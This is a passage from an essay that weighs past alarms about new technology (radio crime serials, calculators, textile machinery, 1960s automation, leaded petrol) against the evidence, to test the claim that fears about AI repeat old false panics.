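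Mary Preston, a pediatrician in San Francisco, tried to measure the harm in *Children's Reactions to Movie Horrors and Radio Crime* (1941). She studied 120 boys and 80 girls aged 6 to 16, all of whom she considered physically and mentally normal. Each child answered an "emotional inventory", a set of questions meant to detect maladjustment, and a parent supplied a full history. She concluded that more than half of the children were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, a habit she thought very difficult to overcome. She compared many children's consumption of these dramas to an alcoholic's drinking. The heavier consumers were more nervous and fearful, had worse health, and had more trouble eating and sleeping.

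The main weakness is the claim that the children were addicted. Preston considered them all mentally normal, so either severe addiction is compatible with good mental health or she was using the word to mean a strong habit. Many children who are not addicted to anything would also find it hard to give up a favorite serial.

Her survey also cannot show whether crime serials harmed children. The serials may have made children nervous, but nervous children may also have been more drawn to them, or a troubled home may have led to both the listening and the bad sleep. Preston writes that she began the study because she was startled by the terror she saw in children. That justified a study, but it would have been better for someone without that first impression to judge the answers.

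Preston's milder claim, that frightening entertainment can upset children after it ends, has held up better. Joanne Cantor, a communication researcher at the University of Wisconsin, surveyed parents in Madison by telephone. Cantor's *Children's Fright Responses to Television and Films* reports that 43 percent of them said something on television had frightened their child so badly that the fear continued after the child stopped watching. The survey relies on parents' memories, and the fear may not have lasted long. It gives some support to Preston's worry about fear but doesn't support her claim about addiction.

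*Chills and thrills* (Dennis, 1998) reviewed popular and scientific periodicals of the 1930s and 1940s and found that the experts they quoted tended to call radio thrillers harmless for most listeners, and perhaps even good for them. These experts had hardly any research to support their view either, and relied on psychoanalytic ideas about emotional release. Psychologists did not study media violence seriously until the early 1960s.

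One of these experts was a Dr. Martin, the director of the Australian Institute of Psychology. In *Horrors Appeal To Small Boys*, a 1939 magazine item, he says he lived on Deadwood Dick adventure stories as a boy and doesn't think radio serials do the average healthy youngster any harm. He was making the argument from past fears, but his evidence was only his own childhood. Josette Frank (1949), who worked for the same Child Study Association whose director had complained about radio, wrote in a pamphlet for parents that people would probably learn to use the new media as they had learned to use books. She still wanted to know what dangers these media held for children.

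The radio scare gives defenders of AI mixed support. Preston's strongest claim, that more than half of American children were in the condition of chronic alcoholics, was almost certainly wrong, because someone would surely have noticed by the time they grew up. But the experts who reassured parents were guessing too. Much of the expert opinion that parents read in the press was calm, which also counts against the strong form of the claim that radio caused a panic.

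### Why the worry keeps coming back

Orben, a psychologist, thinks that worries about new technology follow a cycle. She names it after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder up a hill forever. It has four stages:

1. **Panic creation.** A new technology takes up more and more of children's time. People assume that it will reshape society and that society can do little to reshape it, a view called technological determinism. They then connect it with some trouble that already worries them, such as delinquency or teenage depression.
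2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians win attention by standing up for children, and they ask scientists to find the answers. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for contributing to children's maladjustment. Senator Estes Kefauver made a name for himself by investigating comics, and legislators restricted what they could contain. Adolescent aggression remained a major problem.
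3. **Wheel reinvention.** Researchers have no general theory to carry over from the last technology, so they begin with a crude question, such as whether radio makes children anxious. Only later do they ask which children, which programs, and whether anxious children listen more in the first place.
4. **No progress, new panic.** The research comes too slowly to guide policy. Before it can settle much, a newer technology attracts the public's attention and the funding, and researchers start again from the crude question.

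This account explains well why worry recurs and why research answers it late, but it doesn't show which fears were right. In the fourth stage, people stop fearing a technology because a newer one has come along, whether or not anyone has shown that the old one was safe. So the forgotten panics that defenders of AI like to cite may include some that people forgot before anyone had checked whether they were justified.

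Orben thinks some of the fears were poorly supported. A US task force concluded that violence on television was a major contributor to violent behavior, although important earlier studies had found that television did not make children more aggressive. She does not infer that the next alarm will also be false. She writes that technologies that do serious harm may not have been invented yet, but "it is just a matter of time until they are", and she wants faster research so that people can spot them. Nearly all her examples are media that children use for fun, so a pattern in how people responded to comics and television may not hold for weapons or industrial chemicals.

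Some of the suspicion may come from newness alone. *The Golden Age Is Behind Us* (Smiley and Fisher, 2022) reports four studies with 2,454 adults in total, all recruited online. The first used aerogel, an ultralight porous material that few people know much about. According to *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher* (Wu, 2025), a plan for repeating the experiment, some participants read that aerogel dated from 15 years before their birth, and others that it dated from 15 years after. They all then rated its impact on society from −3 (very negative) to 3 (very positive). Those who believed aerogel was older than they were gave it better ratings.

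In the other three studies, people judged a wide range of real technologies, and their age when a technology appeared strongly predicted what they thought of it. They were more negative about inventions they could remember living without. In Nautilus' *Why are people biased against new technology*, Fisher attributes this to people assuming that anything older than themselves is part of how the world works.

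The aerogel result need not show bias. A participant born in 1990 read that the material dated from either 1975 or 2005, and thirty extra years without a known disaster are a fair reason to think better of a material. This explanation works less well for the real technologies, because people of different ages were judging inventions with the same track record. Even there, people who remember life before an invention may know of a loss that younger people don't notice.

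Smiley and Fisher therefore give the panic claim some support. If people judge a technology more harshly because it is new, their dislike is weaker evidence of danger than it looks. But people who grow up with a technology seem to judge it more favorably because it is familiar, which also makes their approval less reliable as a sign of safety. A society could come to accept a harmful technology just because the people who remembered life without it had died.

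### Calculators in the classroom

When pocket calculators became cheap enough for schools, many people expected pupils to stop learning arithmetic. *Lets Bring Calculators Out of the Closet* (1986), an article in a mathematics teachers' journal, begins its list of mistaken beliefs with the fear that students would not learn "the basics" and that achievement would decline. It also quotes a 1983 observation that many people who doubted the value of calculators had no reservations about putting a microcomputer in every elementary classroom. A general fear of new things can't explain their doubts about calculators, since the microcomputer was newer and more powerful.

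Unlike Thamus's warning, the fear about calculators was easy to test. Researchers taught the same material to pupils with and without calculators, then tested both groups, often without calculators. Some trials of AI in schools now use a similar design. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, that combined 79 reports of such research. It grew out of Hembree's doctoral thesis, *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (1984).

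The 79 reports dated from 1969 to 1982 and yielded 529 effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between the average scores of the two groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely pupils' scores vary. The division puts results from different tests on one scale. A positive number means the calculator group did better.

Hembree kept the tests on which pupils could use a calculator separate from the tests on which they could not:

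| Pupils' ability | Tested without a calculator | Tested with a calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No clear effect | Better at computation and problem solving |
| Average | Better at both, except at computation in grade 4 | Better at both |
| High | No clear effect | No effect on computation, better at problem solving |

The tests taken without a calculator show that, on the whole, the pupils' own skills had not declined. When calculators were allowed, the tests measured what pupils could do with them, which is closer to what the capacity claim is about. Pupils who used calculators also had a better attitude toward mathematics and more confidence in their own ability.

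It is safer to conclude from this research that calculators do no harm than that they make pupils better at arithmetic. According to Barton, in *What Does the Research Say about Achievement of Students*, about half of the studies that Hembree and Dessart combined found no significant difference between the groups. In a 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies, Aimee Ellington found that pupils who used calculators did better in computation and problem solving when they could also use them on the test. When they could not, the results were mixed, but she found no sign that calculators had held back their skills.

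Grade 4, when American pupils are nine or ten, was the exception. Hembree concluded that sustained calculator use in that grade appeared to damage average pupils' basic skills. Barton describes the gap in computation as slight, and adds that these pupils were better at problem solving than classmates without calculators. Perhaps children of this age are still practising written arithmetic and learn it less well if a machine does it for them. The result may also have been chance, since a comparison of many grades and skills will probably produce an odd result somewhere. A later meta-analysis by Brian Smith, which Barton summarizes, found no significant difference in fourth graders' overall achievement.

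The pupils in these studies used calculators alongside traditional teaching, so they were still learning to do arithmetic on paper. The results don't show what would happen to children who had a calculator from the first day of school and never learned long division. Hembree found very few studies of children below grade 3, the group one might worry about most.

Some of the benefit may also have come from better lessons rather than the device. Barton reviewed 52 more recent studies of graphing calculators and algebra software in high schools and colleges, and in most of them the classes that used the technology did better. But most of the studies that tried to isolate the technology's effect by keeping the textbook, homework, exams and teacher the same found no significant difference in overall achievement. On paper-and-pencil procedures, 33 of 51 results showed no difference, and the other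 18 were split evenly between classes that did better with the technology and classes that did better without it.

Calculators are still a good case for defenders of AI. Critics made a specific prediction, researchers tested it many times, and it was mostly wrong. But it took trials to show this, and a list of earlier unfounded fears about technology could not have shown it or revealed the problem in grade 4.

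### Did the pessimists foresee the change and misjudge its value?

*The Doomers Were Right*, an October 2025 essay by the blogger algon33, takes cases that defenders of technology like to cite, including books, textile machines, coffee shops and television, and argues that the critics in each case correctly predicted a change. According to the essay, books made people worse at reciting epic poems, and television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. It argues that the critics exaggerated the damage and did not see how large the benefits would be. The blogger thinks the innovations were worth it on balance.

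If so, the track-record claim fails but the capacity claim still stands. That fits the *Phaedrus* fairly well, and it fits the printing press, whose critics foresaw heresy and errors but not what cheap books would do for someone like Platter. It does not fit calculators, because most pupils learned the basics after all. The blogger offers no evidence that television damaged reading.

The essay also makes it too easy for a prediction to count as right. It credits critics who warned that coffee shops would destroy society, because rebels did meet in them and bring down part of the social order. Very few warnings would fail by that standard. A defender of technology can take the same warning literally and count it as a failure because society still exists. Old warnings rarely specify how much harm would come, to whom, or by when, so whether past pessimists were "usually wrong" or "largely right"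 depends a good deal on who is scoring. The fear that pupils would not learn arithmetic was specific enough to test, which is one reason to give it more weight than the others.

It is also unclear who gets to decide that a loss was worth it. The blogger says the innovations were worth it "in my view", but admits that people in the past would probably think our lives impoverished, because we no longer recite poetry as they did or sing together for entertainment. The final judgment is always made by people who live after the change. Smiley and Fisher's results suggest they will judge the change too kindly, while people who remember the old way of life may judge it too harshly.

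A paper test can show whether children still know how to multiply. But how much it matters if some of them get worse at it depends on what arithmetic is for, and the adults who choose fourth graders' lessons decide that for them. A calculator makes up for the loss if the purpose is to get the right answer, but not if it is to train the mind. Theuth and Thamus disagree about writing in much the same way.

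It also matters whether the people who lose something are the ones who gain. A merchant who forgets his customers' debts because he keeps them in a ledger benefits from the ledger himself, so he can decide whether it is worth the loss. A professional reciter whose audience learns to read has no such choice, and he loses his living while other people gain the books. If we only ask whether human capacity grew overall, we overlook his loss.

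## Were workers right to fear machines?

The handloom weavers of early nineteenth-century England lost most of their income, while other people gained cheaper cloth. Some workers of the period broke machines, and defenders of AI often cite them because Britain grew rich anyway. Economists can check these workers' fears better than Plato's fear that writing would weaken memory, because British records of wages, prices and poor relief survive.

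### What the machine breakers wanted

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and 1816. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, argue that fear of being replaced by machines was only one of the Luddites' motives, and that later accounts have greatly exaggerated it. In Nottingham, where the riots began, workers cared more about low wages and working practices. In Lancashire, they were in a dispute with their employers, and the machines were a convenient target. But in Yorkshire, the wool-croppers, who trimmed the surface of finished cloth, were well organized and clearly wanted to slow mechanization.

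Mokyr and colleagues add that workers' leaders complained about long factory hours, which would be odd if machines had left people with nothing to do. But the people working long hours in the mills were often women and children, rather than the workers who had lost their jobs. Complaints about pay are also hard to separate from complaints about machinery, because an employer who can buy a machine can offer his workers less.

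Farm laborers began a larger wave of unrest in 1830, named after "Captain Swing", the made-up leader whose name they signed on threatening letters. It spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents by 1832. The laborers set fires and, in the second half of 1830 alone, attacked 514 threshing machines. The machines replaced hand threshing, the work of separating grain from its husks, which had supplied up to half of a laborer's winter income. Mokyr and colleagues think the rioters were as angry about cheap Irish migrant labor as about the machines.

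*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) gives the machines a larger role in causing the riots. Caprettini and Voth located threshing machines through agricultural surveys and farm advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, then compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6 percent of the others. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where laborers were already restless, so the study also used an instrument, as Dittmar did for the printing press. This was the share of heavy clay soil in a parish, which helps to predict how much wheat farmers grew there. Wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh at a profit. Parishes with more heavy clay had fewer machines and fewer riots, so this method also indicated that the machines caused riots.

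The size of that second estimate is hard to believe. It implies about six more riots for each additional recorded machine, when the average parish had 0.3 riots and the simple comparison gives an increase of about 0.4. Newspapers mentioned only some of the machines in use, so each recorded one may stand for several. Wheat parishes may also have been restless for reasons unrelated to threshing. Still, the simple comparison is decent evidence that machines contributed to the riots. There was also less rioting near manufacturing towns, where laborers could look for other work.

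Other causes may also have contributed. Voth told the American Economic Association that the riots were like a wildfire. Someone will always throw a match, he said, so the question is why the forest was dry. Bad weather, a poor harvest and the loss of common land had all made laborers poorer or more desperate before 1830.

The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Even so, Mokyr and colleagues count Swing among the few protests that slowed mechanization. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that, for decades afterwards, farmers in the affected areas adopted less new technology and inventors there patented less.

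### The handloom weavers

Machines first made the handloom weavers prosperous. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how new spinning machines supplied Britain with cheap cotton yarn from the 1770s onward. The yarn still had to be woven by hand, because there was no good machine for weaving yet. Weaving was easy to learn and took little money to start, so thousands of people took it up at home, including many former spinners. In the trade's golden age, from about 1780 to 1800, weavers reportedly worked four days a week and earned 40 shillings.

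Their pay then collapsed. The figures below are for the British cotton industry, with weekly pay in old pence (240 pence made a pound):

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 240 | 99 |
| Factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 121 | 124 |

By 1830 a weaver earned 75 pence a week. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income would buy 100 pounds of flour or 55 pounds of meat around 1800, but little more than a third as much by the early 1820s. Weavers were petitioning for help, so they had a reason to exaggerate, but witnesses with no sympathy for them gave similar accounts.

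The power loom cannot explain all of the fall in handloom weavers' pay. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, and pay had begun to fall well before then. The early decline was probably due partly to people continuing to join a trade that anyone could enter. The power loom did much more damage after 1820. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) gives the number of handloom weavers in 1850 as 43,000, so the trade had lost about four-fifths of its workers in a generation.

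Many weavers stayed for so long partly because there were few other jobs in Lancashire, where most of them lived. Power-loom factories employed only 11,000 people in 1820, and their owners preferred women and children, whom they could pay less and control more easily. Some weavers also stayed because they hated the factory. The historian E. P. Thompson described families who worked together at home, talked and sang at the loom, and ate when they chose. A man gave this up when he entered the mill, where workers were called "hands".

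The weavers lost pay and much of what Hoffman calls agency, which is a problem for the capacity claim, at least over these decades. Mokyr and colleagues warn against making the old life sound too pleasant, since people may have worked short weeks partly because they were ill or underfed. That is a fair correction to Thompson, but weavers could still decide when to stop work, unlike factory hands.

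### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told fellow members of Parliament in 1819 that machines did not reduce employers' need for workers, as Acemoglu and Johnson recount. In 1821 he added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, admitting "a considerable change" in his opinions. He now thought that replacing workers with machines was often very harmful to them.

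Ricardo's reasoning relied on the idea of a wage fund, a limited amount of capital from which employers pay their workers. A manufacturer who spends £400 of his £1,000 wage fund on a machine has only £600 left for wages, so some of his workers will lose their jobs even if the machine then makes him richer. According to Mokyr and colleagues, Ricardo considered this a rather special case. He expected higher productivity to eventually increase saving, and therefore demand for labor.

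Other economists tried to preserve most of the older view. Nassau Senior argued in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830) that machinery could lower general wages in only two cases. The first was Ricardo's, in which people build a machine instead of making goods for workers. The second was a machine that used up more of those goods than it produced.

Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' misery changed Ricardo's mind. He had rejected a similar argument when the economist John Barton put it to him in 1817. Between then and 1821 he entered Parliament and sat on a committee that investigated poverty, while weavers protested repeatedly. In August 1819 troops in Manchester broke up a demonstration for political reform that had drawn perhaps 60,000 people. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, and nobody has found a document in which Ricardo gives this as his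 reason.

### How far wages lagged behind output

Other workers could have gained enough to make up for the weavers' losses, but for a long time they gained little. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared output per worker in Britain with the average real wage, which is pay adjusted for the cost of living. From 1780 to 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by only 12 percent. Allen named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s.

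According to Mokyr and colleagues, Charles Feinstein, whose wage index Allen used, found that wages grew by less than 30 percent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s. In *Pessimism Perpetuated*, Feinstein (1998) also adjusted for unemployment, the number of dependants in a family and the costs of living in a city. With those adjustments, the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 percent in about seventy years.

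| Estimate | Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| Crafts | 1770–1840 | +44% | +27% |
| Allen | 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

Crafts disputes Allen's account. He calculates that the 46 percent should have been 39, and he cites two other studies that found wage growth of 35 and 46.5 percent over the same sixty years, though he does not think their wage data are better than Feinstein's. His larger objection concerns the division of income between workers and owners. Labor's share of national income is

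(w / p) ÷ (Y / L)

where w is the money wage, p is the price of what the economy produces, Y is real output and L is the number of workers. Allen had to use workers' cost of living in place of p, because there was no good yearly series for the prices of British output. The two moved apart. Cotton cloth and other exports became much cheaper, while workers spent most of their money on food and rent. With the better price series, Crafts finds that labor's share was 56 percent in 1800 and 60 percent in 1860. Profits did take a growing share, but they took it from landlords.

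Crafts agrees that real wages grew slowly, but he attributes this to slow productivity growth rather than to factory owners getting rich at the expense of workers as a class. By his account, productivity grew by well under half a percent a year before 1830, so there was little gain for anyone to share. He also points out that the population was growing about three times as fast as before 1770. In earlier centuries, growth like that would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so most workers might have been worse off without the new industries. But he calls the effect of mechanization on some workers, such as the weavers, devastating.

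### Why mass unemployment did not follow

Mokyr and colleagues find that machinery did not cause large-scale unemployment during the Industrial Revolution. Their explanation, together with Acemoglu and Johnson's, can be set out in four steps:

1. A machine takes over a task, so an industry needs fewer people for each yard of cloth.
2. Cloth becomes cheaper and customers buy more of it. The industry then needs more people for tasks the machine cannot do, such as repairing machines, supervising the factory and keeping the accounts.
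3. Customers who save money on cloth, and owners who earn more, spend some of it on other things, and the industries that make those things hire more people.
4. Inventors create new products and new kinds of work. A weaver's child could become an engineer or a telegraph operator, and economists of the time did not foresee such jobs.

The first step reduces the demand for labor and the other three increase it, but the increase may be smaller than the reduction. If a machine lets one person do the work of fifteen, customers must buy fifteen times as much cloth to keep the same number of people weaving. The outcome also depends on what other work is available nearby. When machines took over cotton spinning, the cheap yarn created jobs in weaving almost at once. By the time machines took over weaving, they were already doing the spinning, and no other industry was growing fast enough to take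 in the weavers.

Even if everyone finds work, wages may not rise with productivity. Employers base pay on how much one more worker would add to output, which economists call the marginal product of labor. This can be very different from average output per worker. A mill whose machines nearly run themselves produces a lot per worker, but hiring another worker would add little. New tasks do more to raise wages than further automation does, because they give an additional worker something valuable to do.

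Steps 2 to 4 also require that people can do some of the new work better or more cheaply than a machine. This was easily true in the nineteenth century, because machines replaced strength and dexterity but couldn't read, compare things or make quick decisions. Ricardo wrote in an 1821 letter that if machinery could do all the work that labor does, there would be no demand for labor. In 2015, Mokyr and colleagues thought future machines might have many of the abilities that earlier ones lacked, which made it "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different. In a summary for LSE Business Review, they were still skeptical of permanent mass unemployment, because forecasters tend to overlook new products and the jobs that come with them.

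Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* seriously challenges their claim about the Industrial Revolution itself. It studies the women who spun yarn by hand at home, whom most economic historians had left out. Schneider estimates that spinning employed 700,000 people in 1770, or 8 percent of the British population. Machines replaced nearly all of them within a few decades. Textile factories employed less than 1 percent of the population in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

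There were no unemployment statistics, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources, including an 1834 government survey of parishes. Of 1,563 parishes that replied, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women and another 14 percent reported none. He also looked at places that the writer Arthur Young had described around 1770. At that time women could find work in all of these places, and more than 40 percent had spinning work. By the 1830s none reported spinning, and half had little or irregular work for women.

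We cannot tell from these sources how many women were out of work, or how much of the shortage was due to machines rather than the state of farming. But some parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it. The case also explains how Mokyr and colleagues could miss the problem. Many spinners had also done farm work, so losing spinning left them with work in the summer and none in the winter, which few people counted as unemployment. New weaving jobs helped the cotton districts but did little for a woman in a Suffolk village. Schneider calls the episode atypical because few technologies have replaced such a common job so completely.

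### Did workers need votes and unions to gain?

After about 1840, British wages finally grew as fast as output. Acemoglu and Johnson give two reasons. First, railways, heavy industry and new manufacturing methods created tasks for people, especially after 1850, which made an additional worker more useful to employers. Second, workers gained power. Before 1832 fewer than one in ten British men could vote, and the law kept workers from bargaining together, while employers could agree not to hire anyone who had quit a neighboring mill. Acemoglu and Johnson think wages and conditions would probably not have improved as they did without wider voting rights and stronger trade unions.

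Allen's model supports a different answer, that growth would have raised wages anyway. New technology increased the demand for capital, such as machines and factories, and capital was scarce, so profits rose while wages stood still. Owners saved part of their profits and built more machines and factories. By the middle of the nineteenth century there was enough capital for the new technology, and after that wages rose along with productivity. Allen simulated the years from 1760 to 1913 and reproduced both the long wage stagnation and the later growth, with no votes or unions in the model.

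This fit doesn't prove that politics made no difference, because a model can match the record and still omit something that mattered. But the timing somewhat favors Allen. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that real wages were growing steadily by the late 1830s, when political reform had so far mainly given a voice to factory owners. If Crafts is right about labor's share, there was also no large shift from labor to profits for later reforms to reverse.

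Acemoglu and Johnson have a better case on working conditions. Allen's model does not cover the length of the working day or the age at which children started in the mill, and owners are unlikely to have changed these only because they had accumulated more capital. Parliament passed factory laws, and unions negotiated over conditions as well as pay.

### The automation alarm of the 1960s

The labor experts whom *Time* quoted in 1961 expected automation to keep adding to the permanently unemployed, but it didn't. Schneider, who thinks economists are generally too relaxed about technological unemployment, reports that they cite the 1960s because similar fears then came without an obvious rise in rich countries' unemployment rates. The experts' forecast assumed that nobody would intervene, so defending it on the grounds that someone did would require evidence that the intervention made the difference.

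Other forecasts were bolder. In 1935 the American labor economist Ewan Clague expected machines to displace workers faster than industry could reabsorb them. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly quoted a union leader's prediction that within thirty years as little as 2 percent of the world's labor force could produce everything people needed. Thirty years have passed, and far more than 2 percent of people still have jobs. These forecasts are good cases for the track-record claim because they were specific enough to be proved wrong.

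Machines did reduce work, though mostly by shortening the working year. According to figures cited by Mokyr and colleagues, the average worker in the industrialized West worked about 2,950 hours in 1870 and 1,500 in 1998, a decline few people would call a disaster. More recently the reduction has been less even. Between 1965 and 2003, Americans who had not finished high school gained almost ten hours of leisure a week, while college graduates gained less than one. People wanted some of this leisure, but some of it was lost work. The unemployment rate may not show that loss because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for a job.

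Acemoglu and Johnson report that real wages for less educated American workers have fallen significantly since 1980, and they attribute part of the decline to automation. Economists still disagree about how large that part is. So the people who worried about automation in 1961 were wrong about the number of jobs, but some of the workers they worried about may have had good reason to fear for their pay.

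### What "it turned out fine" means

A man who became a weaver at twenty in 1800 would have seen his weekly pay fall by more than half by the time he was forty. The average British wage would only have begun to catch up with output when he was sixty, and by then his trade was about to disappear. Mokyr and colleagues write that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect higher productivity. The weaver would not have recovered, but his family may well have. Mokyr and colleagues also describe the handworkers' painful transition as largely confined to one generation, because weavers' children could go into other trades.

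Mokyr and colleagues conclude that the Luddites' fear that machinery would impoverish workers did not come true. That is right about British workers as a whole by 1900, but machinery had impoverished handloom weavers by 1830, and it also impoverished many of the women who had lived by spinning. Whether the fear was justified depends on whose income one looks at and when. Defenders of AI usually look at everyone's income a century later.

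Britain was arguably right to accept the power loom. A ban would have kept cloth expensive for millions of poor families, and it might have slowed the growth that later made the weavers' grandchildren much better off. But Britain could have accepted the loom without letting the weavers go hungry. They repeatedly asked Parliament for help, and the country could have afforded to do more for them because output per worker was rising, if slowly. Mokyr and colleagues note that modern welfare states can soften such a change in ways that Britain then did not.

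A forty-year-old translator who worries about AI today might hear that the power loom turned out well. If the comparison holds, it gives her some reason to expect that people will be richer in 2100, but much less reason to expect that she will still be able to earn a living at fifty.

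## Which feared technologies did serious harm?

The power loom ruined one trade and eventually made most other people richer. Leaded petrol (gasoline) did wider harm, affecting people in all trades and their children most of all. Critics warned of the danger before it went on sale, but writers who list the foolish fears of the past tend to omit this warning. Hoffman mentions the car, but the fear he reports is about family life.

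### The warnings about leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, General Motors wanted more fuel-efficient engines. An engine wastes less fuel if the piston squeezes the mixture of petrol and air harder before the spark lights it. But under a heavy load the mixture then burns too fast, and the driver hears the engine "knock". Thomas Midgley, a chemist at the company, found that adding less than a teaspoon of tetraethyl lead to each gallon stopped the knocking. Alcohol would also have worked, but Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, think it would have been much less profitable.

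Physicians had known since Roman times that lead was poisonous. In 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would settle on busy streets and become a "serious menace to the public health". The surgeon general, Hugh Cumming, asked General Motors whether it had considered this. Midgley replied that it had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably have too little lead for anyone to detect.

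In October 1924, a man who made tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive, at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and died in a mental hospital. Within days, four of his coworkers also died and another 35 had severe symptoms. The day after the fifth death, the federal Bureau of Mines published animal experiments that it said showed no danger to the public. General Motors had paid for the experiments, and the company that sold the additive had the right to approve the drafts. Several medical scientists and Surgeon General Hugh Cumming thought the Bureau had tested too few animals for too short a time.

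Cumming then called a conference, which met in Washington on May 20, 1925. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records what each side said. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, an authority on industrial poisons, said that lead builds up slowly in the body and usually causes no striking symptoms. She argued that a factory could supervise its own workers but nobody could supervise the whole country. She knew of no lead trade that anyone had made entirely safe. After twelve deaths, Britain had found a substitute for a poisonous warplane varnish in the middle of a war, so she asked American chemists to look for a substitute for lead.

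Grace Burnham, of the Workers' Health Bureau, counted about 767,000 drivers, garage hands and filling-station workers who would breathe more exhaust than most people. She had heard of only thirty people who handled the fuel being medically examined. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson said that 999 out of a thousand ordinary physicians would probably miss a mild case of lead poisoning. Needleman and Gee report that he also predicted conditions would "grow worse so gradually" that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed.

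The other side also had some evidence. Health officials in Ohio had questioned filling-station workers and found no illness. A navy commander had just flown for ten hours with the exhaust blowing in his face, and his doctor found nothing wrong. Francis Patterson, who had run industrial hygiene for the state of Pennsylvania, said this was one more of the hundreds of trades that used lead. He expected street cleaners to flush the lead into the sewers and rivers.

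Frank Howard spoke for the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil owned. He called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would make a gallon of gasoline go 50 percent further, and perhaps twice as far. He said it would be an unheard-of blunder to give it up "merely because of our fears," because "not fears but facts" had to decide the matter. Burnham answered that it was no gift of God to the eleven men it had killed or the 149 it had poisoned.

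Howard had a fair point, since nobody at the conference could show that exhaust had poisoned a single member of the public. But like others who make the panic claim, he treated the alarm as a state of mind, although it came from toxicologists who could explain how the harm would happen. His company had also done little to collect the facts he wanted. Henderson said that three years earlier he had offered to investigate, provided he could do so freely, and that the company had dropped the matter.

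The delegates asked Cumming to appoint seven experts to report by January. They praised the company for already suspending sales, but dropped a clause telling it to keep them suspended. No federal law allowed the Public Health Service to ban the fuel in any case. According to LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*, the authorities let leaded petrol back on the market, to Hamilton's dismay.

### Sixty years of lead

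For several decades hardly anyone outside the industry studied the effects of leaded petrol. In *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, Needleman (1998) calls Kehoe the lead industry's designated spokesman. The industry held that the lead in people's bodies was normal. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists, including Clair Patterson, showed that people carried hundreds of times more lead than people did before the industrial revolution. By the mid-1970s, leaded petrol was putting about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year into the air in the United States and Europe.

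The phase-out that followed was partly due to luck, because new American cars needed catalytic converters to clean their exhaust, and lead ruins the platinum inside them. The Environmental Protection Agency feared that someone would invent a converter without platinum, so it also ordered cuts in lead on health grounds. The companies fought the order as far as the Supreme Court and lost, as the Oxford Lead Symposium recounts. Needleman notes that putting lead into petrol took two years and removing it took sixty.

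McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, tried to add up the damage. Their calculation has three steps:

1. For 1976 to 2016 they used blood tests of 11,616 children aged one to five from a national health survey.
2. There were no such tests before 1976, so they estimated earlier blood levels from the amount of leaded petrol that Americans bought each year. In the years with both kinds of data, the two had risen and fallen closely together.
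3. They sorted everyone alive in 2015 into bands by childhood blood lead, multiplied the number of people in each band by the IQ loss that earlier research associates with that level, and added up the results.

More than 170 million Americans, just over half the population, had at some point had more than 5 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, the level at which US health officials recommended action in 2015. Americans lost a total of 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost an average of 5.9.

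These totals cover lead from paint and pipes as well as petrol, though petrol was the main source from the 1940s to the late 1980s. The figures for people born before the mid-1970s depend on the estimate in step 2. The link between lead and IQ comes from observational studies of children, so other disadvantages may account for part of it. The exposure itself is not in doubt, at least near the peak. According to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, 99.8 percent of young children tested in a survey between 1976 and 1980 were above 5 micrograms.

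A loss of two or three IQ points is too small for a parent or teacher to notice. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, the first convincing evidence of such losses at fairly low lead exposure came in 1979. Hamilton and Henderson had predicted a slow, widespread poisoning that doctors would fail to recognize, but they did not foresee that much of the harm would be a slight loss of intelligence in children.

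Leaded petrol is therefore a counterexample to the capacity claim, because it reduced people's ability to learn. Cars let people do far more than before, but General Motors could have sold cars that ran on something else.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

One bad case does not show that warnings are usually right. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collected fourteen cases of harm that followed ignored warnings, including asbestos, about which there was a credible warning as early as 1898. Because it included only such cases, it cannot show how often warnings are right, and a list of foolish fears has the same fault. Its editors noticed this and invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless regulation, but received none they considered suitable.

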